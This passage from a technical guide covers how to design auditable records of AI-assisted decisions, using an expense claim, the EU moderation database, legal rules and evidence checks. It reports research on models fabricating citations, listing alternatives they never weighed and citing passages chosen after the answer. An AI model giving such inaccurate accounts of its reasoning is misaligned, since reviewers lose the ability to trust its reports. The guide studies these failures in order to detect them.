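    {"id": "E4", "source": "claim-form", "at": "trip end and filing date"},
    {"id": "E5", "source": "hotel-bill", "at": "line 2"}
  ],
  "assumptions": [],
  "pivotal_conditions": {
    "approve_if_all_met": ["2b", "4"],
    "refuse_if_any_not_met": ["2b", "4"]
  },
  "alternatives": [
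    {"decision": "approve", "ruled_out_by": "2b and 4 are unresolved"},
    {"decision": "refuse", "ruled_out_by": "no criterion has failed"}
  ],
  "human_action": null
}
```

The case and the output have separate identifiers because one case can produce several outputs. If the employee sends a screenshot and the system assesses the claim again, the case keeps its number and the new output gets its own record. The policy version has to cover the policy's text, the list of criteria and the decision rule, since a change to any of them can change the decision.

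The two timestamps show whether the reasons were recorded at the time of the decision. In a 2020 ruling that Brandes cites, the US Supreme Court said agencies could later elaborate on the grounds they gave when they acted, but could not add new ones. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after its decision, although a record with a false timestamp would pass.

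Criterion 2 has no entry of its own because it follows from 2a and 2b, and a stored copy could contradict them. The evidence is in a separate list so that several findings can point to the same item. JSON Schema can check that each pointer is text, but a short program has to check links between fields, such as whether "E3" exists in the list or whether the employee filed after the trip ended. Brandes tested schema validation on 164 faulty copies of three invented records. It rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which had an emptied field, a missing domain-specific field or a broken link between fields. Brandes chose the faults, so the counts show which kinds validation misses, not how often real records contain them.

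The uncertainty entries hold no percentages, because a percentage means little until someone has tested how often the system is right. A `null` in these entries means the system noted no doubt. The empty list of assumptions means the system assumed nothing, whereas a missing list could mean nobody had checked for assumptions. The two assumptions VERDICT would have made about this claim would go in this list.

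The alternatives field is the easiest to fill with invented entries. In this record, a program can derive both entries from the decision rule. A language model asked to list alternatives may describe options it never considered, so it seems better to leave the field out unless the system evaluates them.

When a reviewer acts, the system adds the person, time, action and reason under `human_action` and leaves the original decision in place. Brandes's format similarly treats a model's output only as evidence, and requires the record to name the person or system that accepted it and the rule they applied.

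Two of the ten questions Brandes asks of any decision record have no field here: what the decision does not establish, and where someone can challenge it. For expense claims, the answers are probably the same every time (payment doesn't settle how the tax office will treat the expense, and complaints go to the finance department), so they can go in a standard notice. When the answers vary, the record needs fields for them. In one of Brandes's invented records, an image is released for a campaign's web page but not for paid advertising, and anyone who sees only "released" could easily use it in both.

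### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The DSA Transparency Database, the EU's public database of content-moderation decisions, is probably the largest real test of a form like this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that online platforms must send it every statement of reasons the Digital Services Act requires of them, with personal data removed. Online platforms are hosting services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces.

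In about September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day. They came from 367 active platforms, and 43 per cent of the decisions were fully automated. According to Brandes, the database listed 4.7 billion statements by 16 November.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields. These carry most of the reasoning:

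| Field | What it holds | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision ground | Whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's terms | One of two codes | Required |
| Explanation | Why the content falls under that ground | Text, up to 2,000 characters | Required, in the version for the chosen ground |
| Facts | The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Text, up to 5,000 characters | Required |
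| Automated detection | Whether software found the content | Yes or no | Required |
| Automated decision | Whether software decided | Fully, partially or not | Required |

Brandes checked all 35 fields of the schema against the ten questions. The fields fully cover four questions, including who decided and under which rule, and partly cover two. No field covers the other four: why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether someone could derive the decision again, and how to challenge it. In Brandes's sample of real statements, the free text seldom filled these gaps. One statement did include a pivotal condition, that the host could return to short-term rentals by updating its registration details. It is hard to see why more statements don't include one.

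### Fixed codes or free text

A record needs codes that programs can count and act on, and sentences that describe what was particular about a case. The database shows how each can fail.

Codes fail when they overlap. The most reported violation in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that this describes every breach of a platform's terms, including breaches that have their own category. For those breaches, the platform has two correct answers and no rule for choosing between them. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify passages from the terms of 31 services, it chose the catch-all more often than any other category. This is weak evidence, because a human annotator confirmed only 12 per cent of a sample of those choices. But the published definitions clearly overlap, and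 a platform that wants to avoid trouble may well prefer the vaguer answer.

Codes also fail when the right one is missing. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. About three quarters of Facebook's statements gave the content type as "other", with only "account" in the accompanying text, because the schema has no content type for an account. Pinterest used "other" for everything and mostly labelled it "Pin". A designer who reads the "other" entries every month or so can turn the common ones into codes.

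Free-text fields fail when they are filled with template text. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. In the required facts field, 99.5 per cent of Google Shopping's statements used the same standard text, which listed the kinds of information it considers. TikTok used a single sentence in 98.5 per cent of its statements: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." The seller or user learns nothing about their own case from either text. AliExpress was more specific, for example telling a seller that the product's brand name was wrong.

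These figures come from the database's first months, but the statements Brandes sampled in November 2026 suggest the problem persists. Brandes even found it in the example records supplied with Brandes's own format. The records covered five unrelated subjects but had identical sections on how to challenge the decision. A program can easily find template text by comparing many records, but can't recognise it in just one.

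This suggests that in the expense record, the finding should always be a code, and the note should be a sentence that mentions something specific to the claim, such as the 18 euros. If the note would be the same for every claim with that code, the designer can store it once, beside the code's definition, so the model doesn't have to write it.

### Required or optional fields

A designer has to state clearly which fields are required. In January 2024, the database's documentation listed 33 fields. Kaushal and colleagues classified eight as required, 11 as conditionally required and eight as optional, but couldn't tell which category the other six belonged to. The current documentation is clearer about most fields, but one example still gives "yes" and "no" as the only values for "automated decision", which has three codes.

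Optional fields tend to stay empty. The link to the law or the terms of service was blank in 99.9 per cent of the statements that Kaushal and colleagues examined. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from September 2023 to January 2024. They wanted to know how automated moderation relates to the language of the content but couldn't find out, because none of the eight social media platforms had filled in the optional language field.

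Ranucci and colleagues and Trujillo and colleagues both recommend making more fields required, but this remedy has limits. The facts field was required from the start, yet platforms put the template text there. Requiring a field can also lead platforms to enter false data. In one statement that Brandes read, the platform explained that its team didn't know when the content was posted, so it entered the date of the decision to make the upload work.

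It therefore helps to require an entry but accept "unknown" with a reason. The expense record does this with `unresolved`, which the schema can accept only with an uncertainty code and a note. JSON Schema supports such conditions, and the EU database also uses them, requiring a platform that selects "other" as the content type to describe it. The fields that every reader depends on (identifiers, versions, decision and findings) should be required without exceptions. The alternatives field can be optional, since many systems have nothing true to put there.

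### Codes that mean the same to everyone

A completed field can still mislead if the people filling it in interpret it differently. In the data Papaevangelou and Votta studied, TikTok and X each had about 125 million monthly users in the EU, yet TikTok submitted 235 million statements and X only about 608,000. A gap of nearly 400 to 1 suggests the platforms differ in what they report, though TikTok may well also moderate more. Over 99 per cent of decisions applied across the whole EU or European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported noticeable differences between countries.

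The automation fields caused the most confusion. X reported in the database that people made all its moderation decisions, while its published reports described automated tools. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) compared 353 million early statements with the platforms' reports and found a similar conflict for Facebook and Instagram. Both platforms reported removing millions of posts automatically, but neither had marked any statement as fully automated. Their reports and database entries agree only if "fully" and "partially" automated count as the same category.

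On 1 July 2025, the EU aligned the database with a common template for the platforms' own reports, partly to fix such problems. The 2026 audit found that the problems largely remained. Facebook and Instagram still marked no decision as fully automated. The database and the reports should also have shown about the same number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms. Pinterest's figures were close, at 169 million in the database and 184 million in its report. Snapchat's were 0.7 million and 19.8 million, and YouTube's, excluding advertisements, were 0.17 million and 30 million. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data whether the gaps come from error, a different way of counting or a different reading of the rules. They ask for precise definitions of terms such as "partially automated".

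A rationale record can store what the person did, such as confirming the decision, changing a named finding or asking for a document, instead of labelling the decision "partially automated". That label could apply whether a moderator studied one post for ten minutes or clicked "confirm" on a hundred posts in that time. Anyone who wants a degree of automation can work it out from the recorded actions, using one definition for all records.

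### One record per output or per criterion

The expense record covers the whole output and lists the findings inside it. The alternative is a separate record for each criterion. Three claims from one trip could then share a single finding that the trip had approval, and a specialist could redo one finding without changing the others. Separate records may also suit policies with dozens of criteria that different departments assess.

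If each finding has its own record, someone has to reassemble the records for every reader. If the policy changes partway through, the findings may belong to different versions, and a decision computed from them would follow neither version. One record per output is the safer default because it records all the findings at one time, under one set of versions. Each finding keeps its criterion number, so a reviewer can still refer to it separately, and an auditor can collect all findings on criterion 2b across thousands of claims.

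A corrected assessment should get a new record that links to the old one. Overwriting the old record would destroy the evidence of what the system had decided and what the reviewer saw.

### Who sees what

The EU system produces two versions of each statement. The user's version explains how to challenge the decision. According to the European Commission, the public version leaves out this explanation because it matters only to the user. It also omits personal data and the moderated content itself. This protects users, but nobody can judge from the database whether a stated reason fits the post. Papaevangelou and Votta call the missing context a major drawback.

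An employer faces a smaller version of the same choice. The payment system needs only the identifiers and the decision. The employee should get the findings, the notes and the pivotal conditions, written in full sentences. The reviewer needs the evidence as well, and the auditor needs everything. The employer may have to withhold some things from the employee, such as evidence about a colleague or the details of a fraud check.

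The system should store one full record and produce each reader's version by removing fields. If it wrote a separate explanation for each reader, the explanations could differ, and the employee might dispute a reason that the reviewer had never seen. Each version should also mark removed fields as withheld, because an employee who sees no evidence for a finding might otherwise conclude that there was none.

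The designer also has to decide how long each version remains available. Statements in the EU database are searchable for 180 days and downloadable for 18 months, after which the Commission archives them. Overall statistics stay on the dashboard for five years. These periods suit research on recent trends, but an organisation should keep the full record for at least as long as someone can challenge the decision.

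### Changing the schema

When policies change, the schema sometimes has to change too. When the EU revised its database in July 2025, it left older statements unchanged and published a table that matches old codes with new ones. This was sensible, because rewriting billions of old statements would have attributed claims to the platforms that they never made.

The table also shows what can go wrong:

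- "Pornography or sexualized content" was a category in the old schema and has no replacement in the table. Someone who wants to follow such decisions across July 2025 has to guess where they went.
- The code for hate speech stayed the same, but its description changed from "Hate speech" to illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics. That is considerably narrower. A program that counts the code will run without errors and may report a fall in hate speech that never happened.
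- The example record in the European Commission's documentation has no field for the schema version, so a reader has to infer it from the date.

The expense record's `schema` field avoids the last problem, and a few habits should prevent the others. Instead of changing a code's meaning, the designer should retire the code and introduce a new one, with a note on how the two relate. New optional fields are usually harmless, because older programs can ignore them.

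Adding a new decision code can cause errors even though all the old records remain valid. Suppose the employer allows partial payment and adds `pay_part` to the possible decisions. A payment program that handles only `approve`, `refuse` and `refer` might crash, or treat the new code as an approval and pay the full 540 euros. The employer should update the programs before the first such record appears, and any program that receives an unknown code should stop and pass the claim to a person.

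### What the law requires

Several laws already prescribe what a statement of reasons has to contain, and a designer can check the fields against them.

An explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has to cover the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The recorded findings supply the main elements. The system's role is harder to reconstruct afterwards, and only the recorded versions and human action show it. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, it isn't obvious how much force it has before then, and an organisation that relies on a later date should take legal advice.

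US lending law is older and more concrete. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to notify applicants of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Lenders can't just say that an applicant failed to meet their internal standards or didn't reach the necessary score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

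The entries that Facebook and Instagram submitted to the EU database in November 2023 would not meet this standard. They used only two sentences in the facts field, stating that the content or the account had violated the terms of use. A lender who wrote the equivalent would be breaking the rule. The expense record would do better because it gives a specific reason, "The room cost 174 euros a night, and the limit is 170", instead of stating only that the claim does not comply with the travel policy.

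Australian law comes closest to the form of a rationale record. Brandes notes that whenever an Australian statute requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence behind them. A record that lists findings with pointers to the evidence follows this requirement almost literally.

None of these laws expressly requires the decision-maker to state how uncertain a finding is or what would change the decision. A record that only satisfies the law can therefore leave out much of what a reviewer needs.

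### Two older forms for human judgment

Two forms that people have long filled in by hand have fields for uncertainty. One is the GRADE evidence-to-decision framework, which medical panels often use to write treatment guidelines. The panel first writes a precise question that specifies the patients, the treatment and the alternative it is compared with. It then works through about a dozen criteria, such as the size of the benefits and harms, cost, effect on equity and feasibility. For each criterion, the panel selects a judgment from a fixed list, which usually includes "don't know" and "varies", and records the research evidence and any other considerations beside it. The panel also rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Finally, it writes its recommendation and a justification.

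GRADE's format is close to a findings list with evidence and uncertainty, and it shows that experts can work with fixed codes if they also have space to explain them. The main difference is that GRADE has no rule for combining the judgments into a decision. The panel weighs them, so two panels with the same entries can reach different recommendations. That suits questions where advantages must be weighed against disadvantages, but an employee with an expense claim can reasonably expect the same findings to lead to the same answer.

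ICD 203, the US Director of National Intelligence's standard for written analysis, applies to the text as a whole. It has no criterion-by-criterion form because a question such as whether a government will survive the year has no policy to supply the criteria. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. The standard also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent.

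ICD 203 is a clear precedent for including assumptions and alternatives in the expense record, and they matter most when the evidence is thin. Under ICD 203, analysts should also explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, which the expense record can't yet do. Suppose the employee sends a screenshot and a receipt for the extras, and the system approves the claim. The second record should link to the first, state that findings 2b and 4 changed from unresolved to met, and identify the document that changed each one. Otherwise, a reader who finds a referral and an approval for the same 540 euros has to compare the two records line by line to learn why the outcome changed.

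## Recording and verifying evidence

The expense record lists where each piece of evidence is, for example in the comments box of the claim form, but not what the system read there. If the employee edits the comment after the decision, the record will point to text the system never read, and a reviewer won't be able to tell.

### What an evidence entry holds

A complete entry has five parts:

- Source: the document or data item, under the identifier the organisation already uses.
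- Version: a version number or a digest, which is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different digest.
- Location: the page and line, the character positions or the name of the database field.
- Quotation: the exact words or value at that location.
- Relation to the criterion: the passage supports the criterion, contradicts it, or bears on it without settling it.

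The relation ("supports" or "contradicts") should refer to the criterion, not the finding, because a reviewer may later change the finding. The hotel bill contradicts the criterion "the room cost at most 170 euros" whatever the finding is. The relation should be recorded on the link between a criterion and a passage, since the same passage can support one criterion and contradict another.

The language model should supply as few of these parts as possible. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that when models cite real papers, they get the title right most often and the DOI, a code that identifies the publication, least often. Models seem to reproduce meaningful words better than arbitrary codes. So the model can return the quotation and a label such as "document 2", and a program can add the identifier, the digest and the position.

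Evidence against a finding needs its own entry. Suppose the hotel's booking confirmation listed a price of 168 euros and the bill listed 174. A record that cited only the bill would look as well supported as one for a case without conflicting evidence, and the reviewer would have no reason to ask which price the employee paid.

A search that found nothing needs an entry too. An empty evidence list could mean that the system searched and found nothing, that the search failed, or that nobody searched. VERDICT's explicitly empty evidence field shows that the patient's record didn't settle a condition. A search entry also records which documents the system searched, what it looked for and which files it couldn't read. If the employee's proof was a photograph that the software couldn't open, "no proof found" would be true but misleading.

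### TrialGPT

TrialGPT was an early system that attached evidence to each criterion separately. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, built it on GPT-4 to find clinical trials for a given patient. In the version published in 2024, it works in three steps:

1. The model turns a note about the patient into search keywords, which reduce thousands of trials to a few hundred.
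2. For each criterion of a trial, the model writes an explanation, lists the numbers of the relevant sentences in the note, and chooses a label.
3. The system combines the labels into scores and ranks the trials.

The labels for a condition the patient must meet are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". For conditions that rule a patient out, "excluded" and "not excluded" replace the first two.

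Three physicians checked the output for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and rated 87.8 per cent of the explanations correct, 9.7 per cent partly correct and 2.6 per cent incorrect. The output's labels matched the physicians' consensus in 87.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 88.7 to 90.0 per cent for the individual physicians' labels. This comparison slightly favours the physicians, because their labels determined the consensus.

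TrialGPT located relevant sentences about as well. Of the sentences it cited, 90.1 per cent were relevant, and it found 87.9 per cent of the relevant ones, so a reader relying on its citations would have missed about one in eight. The notes averaged only 89 words, and finding the right sentence in a long hospital record is surely harder. A sentence number also doesn't show whether the sentence counts for or against the patient, so the reader has to get that from the explanation.

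Jin and colleagues examined the 26 incorrect cases. In 30.7 per cent of them, TrialGPT answered "not enough information" although a reader could have inferred the answer from the note. Another 26.9 per cent were due to unclear label definitions, which mainly led to confusion between "not enough information" and "not applicable". A designer can prevent some of these labelling errors by defining each label with an example.

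In a small pilot, two doctors screened six patients against six cancer trials. For each patient-trial pair, one doctor had TrialGPT's output and the other did not, and they swapped roles for half the pairs. Screening took 42.6 per cent less time with TrialGPT. The doctors made one wrong decision with it and three without it, too small a difference to support a conclusion. Both had co-written the TrialGPT paper, so they knew the system better than an ordinary user would.

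An anonymous referee complained in the journal's *Peer Review File* that TrialGPT was just GPT-4 with prompts. That also made it easy to rebuild with another model. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Translating evidence into practice*, using the much smaller Mistral 7B and real records from a health centre in Texas. Of 149 patients, 11 were eligible for the trial. The system found nine of them and wrongly selected three others. A coordinator who screened 55 of the patients by hand found only four of the 11. The numbers are small, and Syed and colleagues scored the decision about each patient without checking the passages used to support it.

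*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes TrialMind, which labels studies for a medical review as eligible, ineligible or uncertain on each criterion. *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*, in Journal for Clinical Studies, reports a randomised trial of a tool for screening patients, in which 20.4 per cent of patients proved eligible with AI-assisted screening and 12.7 per cent with manual screening. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports that a trial-matching system tested on 3,804 patients cut the median screening time from about 120 minutes to about 30, including the clinicians' review.

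### Four checks

Four checks are useful before anyone relies on an evidence entry. Running them in this order makes sense because the early ones take little effort, and failing one often makes the later ones unnecessary.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Invented documents, dead links | Words that the document doesn't contain |
| The quotation matches | Invented or altered wording | Genuine words that prove nothing or that mislead out of context |
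| The passage supports the finding | Irrelevant passages, details missing from the passage | False statements in the source, contrary passages elsewhere |
| No stronger contrary passage is missing | One-sided selection | Evidence outside the documents searched |

#### The source exists

When the system works from a fixed set of documents, a program can check that a cited source exists just by looking up its identifier. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, gave six models up to ten articles per question and asked for answers with quotations and source numbers. Between 0 and 2.1 per cent of the citations had a source number that didn't exist.

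Open-ended citation is much less reliable. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18 per cent. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 later models and found that between 14 and 95 per cent of their references were invalid.

Web search helps but doesn't solve the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the addresses didn't work. For 3 to 13 per cent, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy either, so those pages probably never existed. If a page has gone offline but was archived, a reviewer can still read the archived copy.

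Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking addresses. The share of addresses that didn't work fell below 1 per cent, for example from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. It is therefore safer to have a program enforce the result of the check than to let the model decide how to respond.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is invented, since people also make mistakes in references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) allows for this by counting only the increase in unmatched references since before language models. The check therefore needs a third result besides "exists" and "fabricated". *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses "unresolved" for partial matches. When the researchers checked the labels, 97 per cent of "existing" and 88 per cent of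 "fabricated" labels were right, but only 43 per cent of "unresolved" ones. Most of the references wrongly labelled "unresolved" were fabricated, so someone should check unresolved references before the system relies on them.

#### The quotation matches

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for an exact match. In Kartáč and colleagues' test, 93 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations exactly matched the source text at the cited place, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 42 per cent for Mistral Small 4.

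Most of the mismatched quotations were not fabricated. GPT-5.4 often shortened passages with an ellipsis, and its match rate rose to 93 per cent when the check allowed this. Other quotations differed only in formatting or paraphrased the source faithfully. Allowing for these differences, fewer than 2 per cent of quotations from five of the six models were fabricated, compared with over 14 per cent of Mistral Small's. A language model sorted the mismatches and agreed with human labels in 89 per cent of a sample.

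The checking program can also reject genuine quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations in a database of plant and animal traits, and 90.1 per cent matched. Some of the others were genuine but came from an appendix that the program didn't search. Others failed because the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash. The program should therefore compare each quotation with the text the model received, after standardising spaces and typographic marks in both.

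It is tempting to accept near matches as well. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's ideas are, uses a similarity measure of this kind:

similarity = 2M / T

Here M is the number of matching words or other tokens, and T is the total number in both texts. Suppose a source contains "The other hotels were not full" and the model quotes "The other hotels were full". Five words match and the two texts have 11 words in total, so the score is (2 × 5)/11, or about 0.91. OpenNovelty accepts a quotation if its overall confidence score exceeds 0.6, so it could easily accept one that omits a "not". For a rationale record, it seems better to use near matches only to locate the passage, then copy the exact words from the source.

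OpenNovelty also withdraws a judgment that an earlier paper undermines a novelty claim if it can't verify the quotation behind that judgment, a rule worth copying. In the expense record, a "met" finding would become "unresolved" if its only quotation failed verification. The rule will discard some correct findings, as happened in the billing experiment by Hölter and colleagues, but a person can restore them.

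#### The passage supports the finding

An entailment check tests whether a finding follows from the passage cited for it. Models fail this check far more often than the quotation check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 medical questions and gave them sections from four clinical guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of them. The highest rate of full support was 78.3 per cent, from GPT-5-mini. Newer models may do better, but using a stronger model evidently isn't enough by itself to ensure that quotations support the claims.

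The typical fault is a detail in the claim that the quotation doesn't support. Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered the dose and the purpose without mentioning the 12th week. Zhang and colleagues then had another model look for the missing support in the sections that each system had read. This raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support to 85.1 per cent, so most of the evidence was in those sections and Opus 5 hadn't quoted enough of it.

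A designer can therefore allow several quotations per finding and instruct the model to quote evidence for every part of the claim. Such an instruction improved most models' results in the study, though a gap remained. Narrow findings probably help too, since shorter claims had better support. However, Opus 5 did worse than GPT-5.4 at every claim length.

A model or a person can judge whether evidence supports a claim. The model that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with two human judges about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa between 0.81 and 0.86), but both judges had co-written the study. Kartáč and colleagues used veterinary experts as judges, who agreed less closely (0.62 on a related measure, where 1 is perfect). They were generally stricter than the models, and the weakest models were far too lenient. A model can sort the easy cases, but a person should check a sample of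 those it accepts as well as those it rejects.

A finding can be false even when the cited evidence fully supports it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a guideline may be out of date, in which case quoting it accurately leads to a wrong answer.

#### No stronger contrary passage is missing

Checking for omissions is hardest, because the error is something missing from the record. VetScore, Kartáč and colleagues' method for scoring answers, doesn't cover omissions. The adapted TrialGPT in Texas selected a patient whose heart condition had recently worsened, although the trial excluded such patients for safety. Accurate quotations about the patient's other symptoms would not have revealed the mistake.

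A practical approach is to run a second search for the strongest evidence against each finding. The model or person searching should see all the documents, not just the passages already in the record. Any passage they find then goes through the other three checks. Zhang and colleagues' search for missing support suggests that models can do this kind of work, though finding contrary evidence may be harder. A designer can test the search by inserting a contrary sentence into some test cases and counting how often the search finds it.

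A search result applies only to the documents searched. A person can read all three short documents in an expense claim in two minutes, but if a patient has ten years of notes, the rationale record can only show how much of them was searched.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization, where the model answers from what it has already learned and then finds a document that agrees. For example, a model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite any page that mentions this fact.

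Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily such citations change. They gave a model five passages and had it answer a question with one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, left the original source in place, and ran the model again. In one case, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in a Batman film. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of an old Batman television episode.

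With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the citation moved to the altered passage in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The added words caused the move, because without them the rerun would reproduce the original answer and citation. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers showed no improvement. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model may just have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the copied words were in the altered passage. They didn't check individual cases to see whether this explains the moves, and larger models may behave differently.

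A strict support check would probably reject the television summary, since "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't establish which role he played. But no check in the table can detect whether a model chose its answer first and then cited a passage that fully supports it. TrialGPT may also choose sentences to fit its explanation, since it writes the explanation before listing them. The record therefore shouldn't present its evidence as the cause of the decision.

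### The evidence on the hotel price

The evidence on condition 2a, the limit of 170 euros a night, passes every check. The hotel bill exists, and its first line lists a price of 174 euros a night. That exceeds the limit, which a program can confirm without a language model. Nothing else in the file suggests a different price, and three nights at 174 euros plus 18 euros of extras add up to the 540 euros claimed.

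For 2b, the exception for when no room within the limit was available nearby, the only passage is the employee's comment on the claim form. Here are the relevant parts of the record, with an invented comment and a shortened digest:

```json
{
  "criterion": "2b",
  "finding": "unresolved",
  "evidence_links": [
    {"id": "E3", "relation": "inconclusive"},
    {"id": "E6", "relation": "inconclusive"}
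  ],
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "E3", "type": "passage", "source": "claim-form",
     "digest": "9f2c41", "field": "comments", "start": 0, "end": 27,
     "quote": "The other hotels were full."},
    {"id": "E6", "type": "search",
     "sources": ["approval-318", "hotel-bill", "claim-form"],
     "looked_for": "room prices or availability at other hotels",
     "unreadable": [], "result": "nothing beyond E3"}
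  ]
}
```

The claim form exists and the quotation matches it exactly, but the evidence falls short on the support check. The comment is good evidence that the employee said the hotels were full, but it doesn't show that they were. It also leaves out which hotels the employee tried, for which nights and at what price. A model that wrote "met: the hotels were full" would be presenting the employee's statement as fact, and the quotation would make the error look well documented.

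Entry E6 covers the search for stronger evidence on either side. If the trip approval had included a list of nearby hotels with rooms available at 150 euros, that contrary evidence would have outweighed the comment. The system found no such evidence, so 2b stays unresolved.

If the employee now sends a screenshot of a booking site, it gets its own entry and goes through the same checks. The support check has to confirm that the screenshot covers the right town and nights and dates from the day of booking, as the policy requires. A forged screenshot could still pass all four checks, because they compare the record with its sources without testing whether those sources are accurate. To rule out a forgery, the employer would have to contact the hotels, which is a lot of work for a total of 12 euros over the limit.

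## Recording uncertainty

The expense record marks findings 2b and 4 as unresolved and gives the reason for each as a code and a sentence. Many systems would instead attach a number, such as a confidence of 0.6. A number can help decide which claims a person should see, but the person can't tell from it what is wrong.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

A finding can be uncertain for four reasons, and each calls for a different action:

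| Kind | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The employee attached no proof that the hotels were full | Ask the employee for it |
| Conflicting evidence | The booking confirmation lists 168 euros a night and the bill lists 174 | Find out which document is right |
| Unclear policy wording | The policy doesn't say how far away a "nearby" room can be | Ask the policy's owner and add the answer to the criterion |
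| Possible model error | The model may have misread a date on a blurred receipt | Have a person read the receipt |

*RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions that a text can't answer, has separate codes for ambiguity, contradiction and missing information. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), a study of forecasts about armed conflict, ties each of seven kinds of uncertainty to an action. For example, insufficient evidence leads to a search for more sources, and conflicting sources lead to a comparison.

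Models are unreliable at identifying which kind of uncertainty they face. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that they tended to call a question ambiguous and seldom admitted that they were unable to answer it. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), AI agents acted on instructions containing ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", without pointing out the ambiguity.

It is therefore safer for a program to assign the code where it can. The program can record missing information when a required document is absent, and conflicting evidence when one passage supports a criterion and another contradicts it. The designer can mark vague criteria in advance. Only possible model error has no such observable sign, so an estimated probability is most useful there.

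A designer can test the codes with pairs of cases that differ in one detail, like those in *U-Space* (2026). In one version of a case, a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity. The other version replaces "it" with the morning van. A system that reports ambiguity in both versions, or in neither, isn't responding to the wording.

### What one number hides

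Suppose the expense record listed a confidence of 0.6 for both criterion 2 and criterion 4. The reviewer needs a screenshot of what other rooms cost for criterion 2 and an explanation of the extras for criterion 4, though the explanation may not be enough. If the employee replies that the 18 euros were for laundry, the reviewer has all the facts, but the policy doesn't specify whether laundry on a work trip is a personal purchase. More receipts won't settle that, so the policy's owner has to decide, and the decision will apply to every later claim for laundry.

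The 0.6 is also ambiguous, since it could be the probability that the hotels were full or the probability that the finding "unresolved" is correct. The second probability is close to 1, because the file clearly contains no proof. A record should use "confidence" in only one sense, and the most useful one is the probability that the recorded finding is correct.

A model can also be confident when it lacks essential information. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on texts that give ordinary words a special meaning. One contract defined "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered a question about a similar name outside the list, then answered correctly once it saw the definition.

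On questions about invented workplace vocabularies, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the definition raised its accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent. Having the model write its own definition first raised accuracy only to 71 per cent. The model's stated confidence didn't help identify wrong answers. For common words with a new meaning, it ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less often than chance. If a travel policy defines "personal purchases" in an appendix, the model needs the appendix, and a low confidence score is not a reliable sign that the appendix is missing.

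### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. To measure it, someone has to check a sample of findings. Suppose a person checks 300:

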